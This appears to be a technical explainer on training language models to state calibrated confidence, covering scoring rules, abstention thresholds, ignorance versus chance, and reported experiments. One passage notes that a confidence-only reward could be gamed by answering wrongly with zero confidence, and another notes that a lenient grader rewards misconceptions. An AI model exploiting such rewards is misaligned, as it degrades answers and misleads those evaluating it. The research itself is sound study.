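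On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, ranking by accuracy alone puts OpenAI's o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. More training data will not remove the need to abstain, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the pretraining text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

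Their remedy is a penalty for errors. Choose a threshold t, and let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Answering then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. With t = 50% an error costs 1 point, and with t = 75% it costs 3. Offering t points for abstaining and nothing for errors gives the same incentives. Kalai and colleagues also want the question to state the rule, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when errors are expensive.

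The paper illustrates the problem with four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced correct answers, so it would lower their scores on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

A single threshold reveals little about confidence. It only separates answers above t from answers below it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, which Wu, Liu and colleagues published in December 2025, turns the idea into a training reward by averaging over thresholds. Imagine a separate quiz for every t between 0 and 1. A stated confidence of q means that the model answers in every quiz with a threshold below q and abstains in the rest. In the general form that Tan and colleagues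 give, its total is

if right: ∫₀^q w(t) dt

if wrong: −∫₀^q w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

where w(t) is the weight of each quiz. The result is a proper scoring rule. Entering a quiz is worth (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, which is a gain if t is below p and a loss if it is above. By stating q = p, the model enters every quiz that is worth entering and no others. Overstating its confidence would enter it into quizzes where it loses on average, and understating would keep it out of some where it would win.

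Damani and colleagues' reward is one of these averages. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², which is their formula. If every quiz has equal weight, a right answer earns q and a wrong one q + ln(1 − q). Tan and colleagues call that version the Brier-log hybrid. They also prove the converse, that every reward meeting their three conditions is an average of this kind plus one fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers. Correctness-only reward is the extreme case where every quiz has zero weight and only the fixed amounts remain.

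### How the choice of reward biases the errors

All the rewards that strictly pass the conditions have the same optimum, but they differ in how much reward the model loses by missing it. The table shows this loss for an answer with a 70% chance of being right when the model states 90% or 50% confidence. "Overconfidence-4" is a reward that Tan and colleagues designed to penalize overconfidence lightly.

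| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The hybrid penalizes overstatement almost three times as heavily because it gives more weight to the quizzes with high thresholds, where a single error carries a very large penalty.

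The trained models mostly followed this order. On BigMath, the model trained on correctness alone was the most overconfident. The model trained with a version of the overconfidence reward that barely penalized misstatement was only slightly better. The Brier and hybrid rewards both gave good calibration. Tan and colleagues found similar trends with other data and with two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses were in an invalid format.

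The differences among the strictly proper rewards would disappear if training reached the optimum, so a developer who picks one of these rewards for its bias is relying on training not to reach it.

A reward can also meet every condition and still harm accuracy, as the hybrid did. On easy DeepMath questions, the model trained with the hybrid got 33% right, against 51% with the Brier reward and 53% with correctness alone. A weak incentive to improve may explain part of this. All three rewards favour the better answer, but on the hardest questions the hybrid and the Brier reward favour it only weakly. Compared with the correctness-only reward, when the chance of being right is 10%, a small increase in that chance is worth about a tenth as much under the hybrid and about a fifth as much under the Brier reward.

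### How close to the optimum is close enough?

A guarantee of calibration would be of little use if it held only for the best of all possible models, because no real training run finds that model. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the guarantee can fail even when training finds the best model of its type.

Their example is logistic regression, which uses an S-shaped curve to turn a number x into a probability. Half the cases have outcome 0, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1. The other half have outcome 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore 0% when x is below −1, 50% when x is between −1 and 1, and 100% when x is above 1. An S-shaped curve can't follow these steps. The curve with the lowest log loss predicts 75% at about x = 0.76, where the true probability is 50%. Always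 predicting 50% would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss, so minimising this proper loss moves the method away from calibration.

The failure arises because logistic regression can't change every "75%" to "50%" while leaving its other predictions alone. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its predictions would lower a strictly proper loss. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time when it states 90%, replacing each "90%" with "70%" raises its average reward on those answers by 0.04. If no such replacement helps, the model is calibrated, even if its answers are poor. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument about pretraining relies on a similar test for whole answers.

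They also prove a version for models that are only nearly optimal. Let the gap be the most that any smooth relabelling could reduce the average squared error, where "smooth" means that similar confidences receive similar corrections. Let the smooth calibration error be a relative of ECE that avoids its abrupt jumps. Then

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

This applies directly to a language model's stated confidence under the reward of Damani and colleagues. Relabelling the confidence does not change the answers, so it affects only the Brier term. If no smooth relabelling could raise the average reward by more than 0.01, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1.

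Because of the square, that bound is weaker than it looks. A model that overstates every confidence by ten percentage points loses only 0.01 in average reward, so correcting the problem improves the reward very little. The reward is also noisy. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.91 if the answer is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. Comparing the average reward for stating 80% with that for stating 70% would take about 9,500 answers of each before the typical error in the comparison shrank to the size of the true difference. The main run by Damani and colleagues had 640,000 answers (20,000 questions with 32 answers each), which is plenty to correct a general tendency to overstate confidence, but a mistake confined to one narrow kind of question would be much harder to correct.

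Large neural networks may get close enough. Błasiok and colleagues point out that a few extra layers can carry out a simple relabelling, so if a network has been trained until no easy improvements remain, relabelling should no longer reduce the loss. They prove a result of this kind for methods that minimise a proper loss plus a penalty on complexity, as long as relabelling adds little complexity. For deep networks trained in the usual way, they present the argument as a heuristic. The argument also requires the loss to be low on new data. An earlier generation of image classifiers, trained until they fitted small datasets perfectly, was badly calibrated.

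A language model can express the necessary relabelling, since it can write "70%" as easily as "90%". Damani and colleagues also train on each question only once, which limits memorisation of the answers. However, the heuristic assumes ordinary training on a proper loss, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce figures that the model already produces. A model that writes "90%" in nearly every response may keep doing so even though "70%" would get a higher reward. The theorem by Błasiok and colleagues implies that such a model is miscalibrated, but it doesn't establish whether training will correct this.

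### Calibrated relative to what?

Relabelling can only change the confidence figures attached to groups of answers that the model already separates. A model that perfects its figures this way is calibrated, but its discrimination, or ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, may be no better than before.

This limit is built into the meaning of p. Once the model has written an answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so in one sense its probability of being right is already 0 or 1. In a footnote to their theorem, Damani and colleagues add that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain. The p in the guarantee is therefore the success rate among all the answers that look the same to whatever process produces the confidence. (It may be below 1 because the model lacks knowledge or because the outcome involves real chance. The reward treats both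 alike.)

The example with 200 questions shows what follows. When a model reports calibrated figures, its average reward is

average reward = (overall accuracy)² + variance of the success rate between groups

This gives 0.36 for the model that writes 60% for every answer and 0.45 for the one that writes 90% for some and 30% for others. A model that could perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones would write 100% for the right ones and 0% for the wrong ones, and would score 0.60. All three are perfectly calibrated, and each scores as high as possible given the information it uses.

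The reward doesn't depend on where that information comes from. In the earlier example of easy geography and hard chemistry questions, a model that bases its confidence on the topic gets the same reward, 0.45, as one with an internal signal that separates the same two groups. Good calibration after training is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge, even when every condition of the theorem holds.

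A model that is calibrated overall can also be badly miscalibrated on particular groups of questions. The model that gives 60% confidence on every question overstates its chances of being right by 30 percentage points on the hard half and understates them by 30 points on the easy half. Someone who asked it only chemistry questions would find it very overconfident.

### The grader and the training questions

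The reward never measures whether an answer is true. It measures whether the grader accepts it, and the best report is the probability of acceptance. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the best report is

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.73

so training would teach the model to be underconfident by seven percentage points. A lenient grader would teach it to be overconfident. The choice of answer can suffer too. If the grader accepts a popular misconception 90% of the time and the truth only 80% of the time, the misconception earns 0.81 and the truth 0.64.

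Graders in these experiments are often crude. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact match with a reference text, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. In mathematics, they found that the automatic checker's errors could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers to make checking nearly perfect. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors may affect a model's confidence. Evaluating the model with the same grader would hide the problem, because the model's stated confidence would match the grader's marks.

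Finally, the guarantee applies to an average over the training questions. Suppose a model has learned to write 90% for geography because it gets 90% of the geography questions in training right. On more obscure geography questions, it might get only 40% right. If it still writes 90%, its average reward on them is −0.09, compared with 0.16 if it wrote 40%. But the reward couldn't correct the figure, because those questions weren't in the training. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.03 on that dataset and 0.21 on average over six others.

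A change in the mix of questions can upset calibration even if no new kind of question appears. If half the geography questions in training are about capitals, which the model always gets right, and half are about rivers, which it gets right 80% of the time, a stated confidence of 90% is calibrated for geography as a whole. It becomes overconfident when users ask mostly about rivers. Stated confidence stays calibrated on new questions only if the answers given at each confidence level keep the same success rate. This is more likely when confidence is based on a signal that tracks what the model knows than when it is based on topic or phrasing, which may stop predicting success when the questions change.

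## Can single right-or-wrong outcomes teach a model to tell ignorance from chance?

Single outcomes can't by themselves teach a model to tell ignorance from chance, because the same stated probability earns the same average reward whether the model is ignorant of a fact or predicting a coin toss. Suppose a model is asked whether a fair coin will land heads and whether an obscure river is longer than 200 kilometres. If it knows nothing about the river, it should say 50% both times. Its uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from chance in the thing predicted, while its uncertainty about the river is epistemic, which means it comes from not knowing something it could know. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates the difference with a die, since a person can find out how many sides it has but not which number it will land on.

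Suppose the model can write any statement, such as "50%" or "50%, but an atlas would settle it". A scoring rule gives that statement a score of a if the outcome is yes and b if it is no. Half of all coin tosses land heads, and about half of the claims on which the model is this ignorant are true. The statement's average score is therefore (a + b)/2 in both cases, so the same statement scores best for both the coin and the river.

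The two cases do differ in where the loss comes from. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) splits the expected loss into a part that no knowledge could remove and a part due to imperfect knowledge. For the Brier score, with a stated probability q and a true probability θ, the split is

expected penalty = θ(1 − θ) + (q − θ)²

| Question, with a stated 50% | True probability of yes | Loss from chance | Loss from ignorance | Total |
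|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| River that is longer than 200 km | 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| River that is shorter | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Training uses only the total uncertainty, which combines ignorance and chance. A model may still have learned that coin flips are random from its pretraining text, which often mentions it, but the reward doesn't train it to say so or to work out the source of uncertainty in less obvious cases.

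### Why a better loss function doesn't help

A single percentage has no room for the distinction, so several methods have a model predict a spread over possible probabilities instead. For the coin, an honest model would put all its weight on 50%. For the river, it would put half its weight on 0% and half on 100%. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that training cannot be relied on to make these spreads honest. Their argument has four premises:

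1. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true probability. An honest learner starts with a wide spread and narrows it to the true value as data accumulate.
2. There is no objectively correct spread to learn. The true probability for a given question is one fixed number, and the spread only describes what the learner believes about it.
3. The training data don't contain the true probability either, only outcomes such as heads or tails.
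4. A loss function must therefore compare a spread directly with an outcome.

Using only outcomes doesn't by itself mean this must fail, because ordinary proper scoring rules also use only outcomes and still favour the true probability. Bengs and colleagues therefore examine the losses that other researchers had proposed.

The simplest way to score a reported spread of probabilities is to average an ordinary loss over it. Suppose a learner believes that a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with equal weight on each. If it reports that spread and the coin lands heads, its average Brier penalty is (0.49 + 0.09)/2 = 0.29. If it instead claims to be certain that the probability is 50%, the penalty is only 0.25. The penalties are the same for tails, so the learner always scores better by claiming certainty it doesn't have. Bengs and colleagues prove that with the usual losses, the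 best report is always complete certainty about the probability, however little data the learner has.

An obvious fix is to add a penalty for narrow spreads. In simulations, Bengs and colleagues varied the weight of this penalty and measured the uncertainty that remained after repeated tosses of a fair coin, on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 10 (no idea at all).

| Weight of the penalty | Uncertainty after 10 tosses | Uncertainty after 100,000 tosses |
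|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.9 |

With the larger weights, uncertainty falls as data accumulate, as it should, but the amount of uncertainty depends mostly on a number the developer chose. For a coin that lands heads only 5% of the time, the figures after 100,000 tosses were almost the same. Bengs and colleagues prove that the method fails when the weight is too small or too large, but they leave open whether a weight in between could work.

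Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend the argument to loss functions in general. The main point takes only a line of algebra. If the learner's belief has an average of m, the expected loss for any report R is

expected loss = m × loss(R, yes) + (1 − m) × loss(R, no)

A report's expected loss depends on the belief only through the belief's average. The honest beliefs about the coin and the river both average 50%, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. No loss function can therefore make one report the single best choice for the coin and a different one the single best choice for the river.

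The theorem in the 2023 paper covers two broad types of loss, and Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that these don't include every possible loss. For one type, the theorem appears to be too strong. It implies that an honest report can't tie for best, but an honest report does tie if the loss is the Brier score of the spread's average. Every other spread with the same average ties too, so this loss still gives no incentive for honest reports.

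Single outcomes can't reveal afterwards whether a model has confused ignorance with chance, either. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls a predictor epistemically calibrated if, for each spread it predicts, the outcome is yes as often as the spread's average implies. A predictor that swapped its spreads for coins and rivers would still meet this definition, because the answer is yes half the time in both groups.

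Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about one's own ignorance has to be Bayesian, meaning it starts from a prior belief that influences the result. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) accepts that minimising a loss can't capture this kind of uncertainty, but cautions against concluding that it has no value for people making decisions.

### Scoring two outcomes together

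The argument fails if the training data contain two independent outcomes for the same question. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict both outcomes and lets it see the first before it predicts the second. Seeing the first toss of a fair coin doesn't help the model predict the second. But if one geographer says that the river is longer than 200 kilometres, another competent geographer will say the same, so seeing the first answer helps a model that doesn't know the river's length. A model that predicts better after seeing the first answer must therefore have been missing some knowledge.

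The measure of cheating is the covariance between the two outcomes:

covariance = P(both yes) − P(yes)²

| Question | P(yes) | P(both yes) | Covariance | P(second yes) after seeing a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, tossed twice | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Coin that favours an unknown side, 70% to 30% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Unknown fact, checked twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

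An ordinary proper scoring rule can now distinguish ignorance from chance, because the correct prediction for the pair is different in each case. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, the covariance it predicts between the two outcomes equals the variance of the true probabilities among all the questions that look the same to it. That variance is an objective target, unlike the model's private belief, so the premise that there is nothing objective to learn no longer applies.

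Many outcomes aren't enough if the loss scores each one separately. In simulations, Bengs and colleagues trained a learner on 100,000 tosses of the same coin, but its loss was a sum over single tosses. A pair of outcomes shows only the variance, not the full shape of the spread. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the method to larger groups of outcomes, which show more of the shape as they grow.

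Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label, so a model could be uncertain because people disagreed or because it had not learned to recognise the object. The better of their two pair-trained networks estimated its average squared error at 0.054, close to the true figure of 0.052. A group of eight ordinary networks, whose disagreement is a common measure of ignorance, estimated 0.014 when the true figure was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the group's error nearly tripled but its estimate stayed at 0.014.

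Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch to make true statements about the digits of pi, such as "that's an even number". Token probability is a poor measure of confidence here, because every digit has many true descriptions. They instead divided a statement's probability by its probability after the model had seen the same statement as someone else's answer. For a digit the model had not learned, the probability of "Sure, that's six" rose from 0.8% to 3.2%, which gives a confidence of about 0.25. False statements were generally slightly rarer than these confidences implied, as the theory predicts. Confidence should never exceed 1, but in rare cases, usually after a garbled first answer, it came out at 10,000 or more.

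These experiments used supervised learning, but a reward could also use pairs of outcomes. The model would state its ordinary confidence and the probability that both outcomes are yes, and a second Brier term would score that joint probability. The best joint probability to state would be 25% for the coin and 50% for the river.

The data can be hard to get. An election happens only once, so nobody can collect a second independent result. Copying the first result would make things worse, because the two results would always agree and every election would look like a fixed fact that the model had failed to learn. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that paired responses won't exist for every dataset.

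### When does the distinction matter?

For much of the training described so far, it does no harm that Damani and colleagues' reward treats ignorance and chance alike. A school mathematics problem has one fixed answer. If the grader is also correct, no chance is involved once the model has answered, so a stated confidence of 70% can only reflect the limits of what the model knows or can work out. A second figure for ignorance would be redundant, because the covariance is always p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.7.

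The same shortcut fails when chance is involved. In the photograph experiment, a network that used p(1 − p) to measure its ignorance estimated its squared error at 0.142, more than twice the true value of 0.065, because the formula counts all disagreement between people as ignorance. Forecasts of future events have the same problem.

Noisy grading adds chance even to questions with fixed answers. Suppose a grader accepts no wrong answers but rejects 30% of right ones at random. A model that is certain of its answer should state 70% confidence, the same as a model with a perfect grader and a 70% chance of being right. Grading each answer twice would distinguish the two cases, because the first model's answer would be accepted both times in 49% of cases and the second's in 70%. This only works if the grader's errors are independent. An automatic checker that always rejects the same wording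 would make the same mistake twice.

*MAQA* (2024) finds that existing confidence measures become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when a question has more than one right answer. The drop was much smaller on a set of ambiguously worded questions, most of which still called for a single answer.

Rewarding single outcomes can teach a model something about its ignorance if the model can act on it. Suppose the model can look up an answer before responding, for a penalty of 0.1. Under the reward used by Damani and colleagues, looking up the river raises its average reward from 0.25 to 0.90, while trying to look up the coin toss lowers it from 0.25 to 0.15. Training would therefore teach the model when a search helps, but its stated confidence without a search would still be 50% for both.

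### Does it help to give several answers?

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty over the three. They train Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis, where several conditions can count as correct, on programming tasks, and on a version of HotPotQA with one or both relevant passages missing. The table compares the calibration error of the model's top answer with that of a model trained to give a single answer and confidence.

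| Task | ECE, trained on one answer | ECE, trained on three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Programming | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| HotPotQA with missing passages | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The model became worse calibrated on HotPotQA because it tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The reward favoured lower totals, but the model did not try them often enough during training to learn this. It was also less accurate on medical diagnosis, where its top answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained to give one answer.

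A list of answers, each with its own confidence, can distinguish some cases that a single confidence can't. If a question has two valid answers and the model has learned both, it can give each one 100%. If only one of the two can be right and the model can't determine which, it should give each 50%.

But this doesn't solve the original problem, because the reward still compares each confidence with a single outcome. The best list is "heads, 50%" and "tails, 50%" for the coin, and "yes, 50%" and "no, 50%" for the river. In an example from Puri and colleagues, the model gives a feverish patient who is coughing up blood a 40% chance of tuberculosis, 30% of pneumonia and 30% of bronchitis. A doctor can't tell from these numbers whether the symptoms fit all three diseases or the model lacks the medical knowledge to rule any of them out.

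## What happens when language models are trained on calibration rewards?

After training on a calibration reward, language models no longer report near-certainty on every answer. On questions like those in training, their stated confidence ends up much closer to their accuracy. It usually also becomes better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but that gain varies far more between experiments.

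### The main experiment

Damani and colleagues started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question needs facts from two paragraphs, which normally come mixed with eight related ones that don't help answer it. To create more uncertainty, they removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third. Every question had eight paragraphs, so the model couldn't tell that relevant ones were missing by counting.

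For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. GRPO compared 32 of these responses at a time, and the reward was correctness minus the Brier penalty. The researchers also trained a second copy of the model on the same questions, rewarding only correctness. This copy never stated a confidence during training, so at test time they added a line to its response to prompt for one.

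The table shows the results on 1,000 test questions with both relevant paragraphs present. The last three rows use the correctness-only model's answers but take the confidence from a classifier, a linear probe or the answer probability instead of from what the model wrote. The classifier is another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to judge whether a solution is right. The probe uses the model's last layer, and answer probability is the average probability of the answer's tokens.

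| Source of the confidence | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, stated | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness-only reward, stated | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Calibration reward, stated | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Correctness-only, classifier | 63.0 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Correctness-only, linear probe | 63.0 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Correctness-only, answer probability | 63.0 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

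The model trained only for correctness stated between 90% and 100% confidence in nearly all its answers. Its scores matched those of a model that always states 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time. The calibration reward reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.03. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about three points.

Most of this improvement came from matching the model's overall confidence to its average accuracy. If the correctness-only model had written "63%", its average accuracy, after every answer, its Brier score would have dropped from 0.37 to 0.23. The calibration reward lowered the score to 0.21, so stating the average every time would have achieved about five sixths of the gain. But the trained model also learned to distinguish, to some extent, between its right and wrong answers. Many of its stated confidences fell between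 40% and 80%, and the share of right answers rose with the stated confidence.

Answer probability has the highest AUROC in the table but nearly the worst ECE. The correctness-only model therefore still had information about which of its answers were right, although its written confidence carried none of it. The probe has a fairly good ECE but hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC figures have margins of about 0.04, so the experiment can't reliably rank the calibration reward, the classifier and answer probability by how well they separate the two. The calibration reward clearly improved the model's written confidence, but there is no sign here that it gave the model better information about which answers were right.

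On 500 test questions with paragraphs missing, as in training, the model's AUROC rose to 0.80. Some of this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones probably comes from a surface cue, because anyone who read the paragraphs could notice when the evidence was missing and see that a wrong answer was likely.

### Mathematics and other models

In another run, Damani and colleagues trained the same pretrained model on 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection. Averaged over three mathematics tests, ECE was 0.10 with the calibration reward and 0.26 with the correctness reward alone, and accuracy was almost the same (72.7% and 72.9%, respectively). AUROC was 0.67 with the calibration reward and 0.47 with correctness alone, but the separate classifier reached 0.78.

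The model's written analyses of mathematics stayed generic. In one example, it had to count the different films that a group of friends had watched. It failed to subtract some of the films they had watched together, but its analysis raised doubts about the wording of the problem instead. To improve the analyses, Damani and colleagues added a short supervised stage before the reinforcement learning, using 500 of the model's own solutions and analyses of them by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. These examples contained no confidence figures. AUROC rose to 0.78 and ECE fell to 0.08. On mathematics, training with reward alone matched the classifier on level, but matching it on discrimination required outside data.

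The calibration reward also made ECE worse in a case that the average doesn't show. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, ECE was 0.12 for the model with the calibration reward and 0.05 for the correctness-only model. The correctness-only model was right 91% of the time, so being nearly certain of every answer did little harm to its ECE.

The HotpotQA result holds up only partly with other starting models.

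| Model trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, correctness only | 61.7 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, calibration reward | 61.3 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness only | 62.7 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, calibration reward | 61.8 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Either model would get a Brier score of about 0.24 by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. OLMo only matched that score, and Qwen3-8B did worse. Qwen3-8B is the newer model, so a better starting model evidently doesn't guarantee a better result.

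### Does the reward do the work, or the written analysis?

Damani and colleagues paired the calibration reward with a prompt that asked for an analysis of uncertainty. That analysis might improve confidence estimates even without the reward, so they tested both trained models with and without the analysis.

| Reward in training | Analysis at test time | Average length in tokens | Brier score | ECE |
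|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Yes | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Calibration | No | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Correctness only | No | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The reward lowers ECE by about 0.3, and the analysis lowers it by 0.03 to 0.06. Without the analysis, however, the model with the calibration reward has a Brier score only slightly better than the 0.24 it would get by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. The reward seems to correct the model's overall confidence largely by itself, while the analysis helps the model be more confident on the questions it is more likely to answer correctly. The model in the second row wrote analyses throughout training and stopped only at test time, so a model that never wrote them may perform differently.

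The analysis may not add any information that the solution lacks. Damani and colleagues removed the confidence figures from the model's responses and trained classifiers of three sizes to judge from the remaining text whether the answer was right. The two smaller classifiers did better when the text included an analysis. The largest, with seven billion parameters, did about as well with the correctness-only model's solutions, which had no analysis. This suggests that a large enough classifier can find the signs of a likely error in the solution itself, and that the analysis makes those signs easier to detect.

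### Do the confidences in rival answers add up?

If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in its different answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. To check this, Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. For example, if some responses give an actor's nationality as French with 60% confidence and others give it as Italian with 40%, the total is an acceptable 100%, but it would be 200% if every response stated 100% confidence.

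On HotpotQA, the totals from the model trained with the calibration reward clustered tightly around 100%. On datasets it hadn't trained on, its totals often exceeded 100%, though by less than the correctness-only model's.

Unlike ECE, this test shows whether a model states lower confidence on questions where its own answers vary. A model that always states 62% would total 62% when all its responses agree and 186% when it gives three different answers. To keep the total near 100% in both cases, a model has to adjust its confidence even though it writes each response without seeing the others. It could do this using an internal signal of uncertainty, or by recognising the kind of question on which its answers tend to vary, such as one with a missing paragraph. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

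When Damani and colleagues kept the answer fixed and resampled only the analysis, the stated confidence usually changed little. Averaging the confidence from several analyses improved the Brier score only modestly, so random variation between analyses isn't the main source of the remaining error.

### Rewarding confidence in answers already given

A model that is rewarded only for its confidence can earn a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by not training the model on its answers. The model answers first, and the answer is then treated as part of the question. The model then separately writes a whole number from 0 to 10 for its confidence, and only that number earns a reward. The reward is the logarithmic score, with probabilities cut off near 0 and 1 so that a confident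 error doesn't receive an infinite penalty.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, without supporting text. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward instead of comparing a group of answers. ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%.

This gain in discrimination is much larger than the one on HotpotQA, but much of the information needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones was available before training. For the untrained model, the probability of the answer's wording had an AUROC of 0.78, and agreement between repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on the model's activations also reached 0.82, with an ECE of 0.02. Training with the reward raised the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from far below these values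 to slightly above them.

The method improved discrimination in every model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues tried, but the level was less reliable.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
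| Gemma-2-9B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The two Qwen models' confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones very well, but they differ from the actual success rates by 13 to 15 percentage points on average. Replacing each score with the actual success rate of the answers given that score would raise the reward, so by the test of Błasiok and colleagues, training stopped short of the optimum.

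They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers and the model states its confidence in each answer it lists. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08, but AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.69.

Damani and colleagues tried a similar method on HotpotQA and got a much weaker result. They took their correctness-only model and applied a Brier reward to its analysis and confidence, leaving the reasoning and answer alone. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, so the model had learned little beyond its average accuracy. They suspect that correctness-only training left the model's output with too little variety to learn from. They also suggest that learning to answer and learning to state confidence may help each other.

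The success of *Rewarding Doubt* suggests that joint training isn't necessary, at least for recalling facts. Differences between the tasks may matter more. Trivia questions range from famous facts to very obscure ones, which makes it easier to tell what the model is likely to know. Also, when a response is a single number, the reward applies directly to that number, whereas a reward for an analysis is spread over a hundred or more tokens.

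### Harder mathematics

Wu and colleagues first tried to train abstention directly. They put a threshold t in the prompt, told the model to answer only if its confidence was above t, and set the penalty for wrong answers according to t. They drew a new t at random for each training example. But the model's refusals barely depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer had no penalty.

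They then had the model state a confidence and scored it over all thresholds at once, so each response provided information about every threshold instead of one. They used the version of this score that equals the reward of Damani and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with PPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME, an American school competition. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE.

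| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 29.1 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Correctness-only reward | 36.1 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Calibration reward | 39.5 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| PPO critic | 38.7 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, prompted for a confidence | 68.0 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

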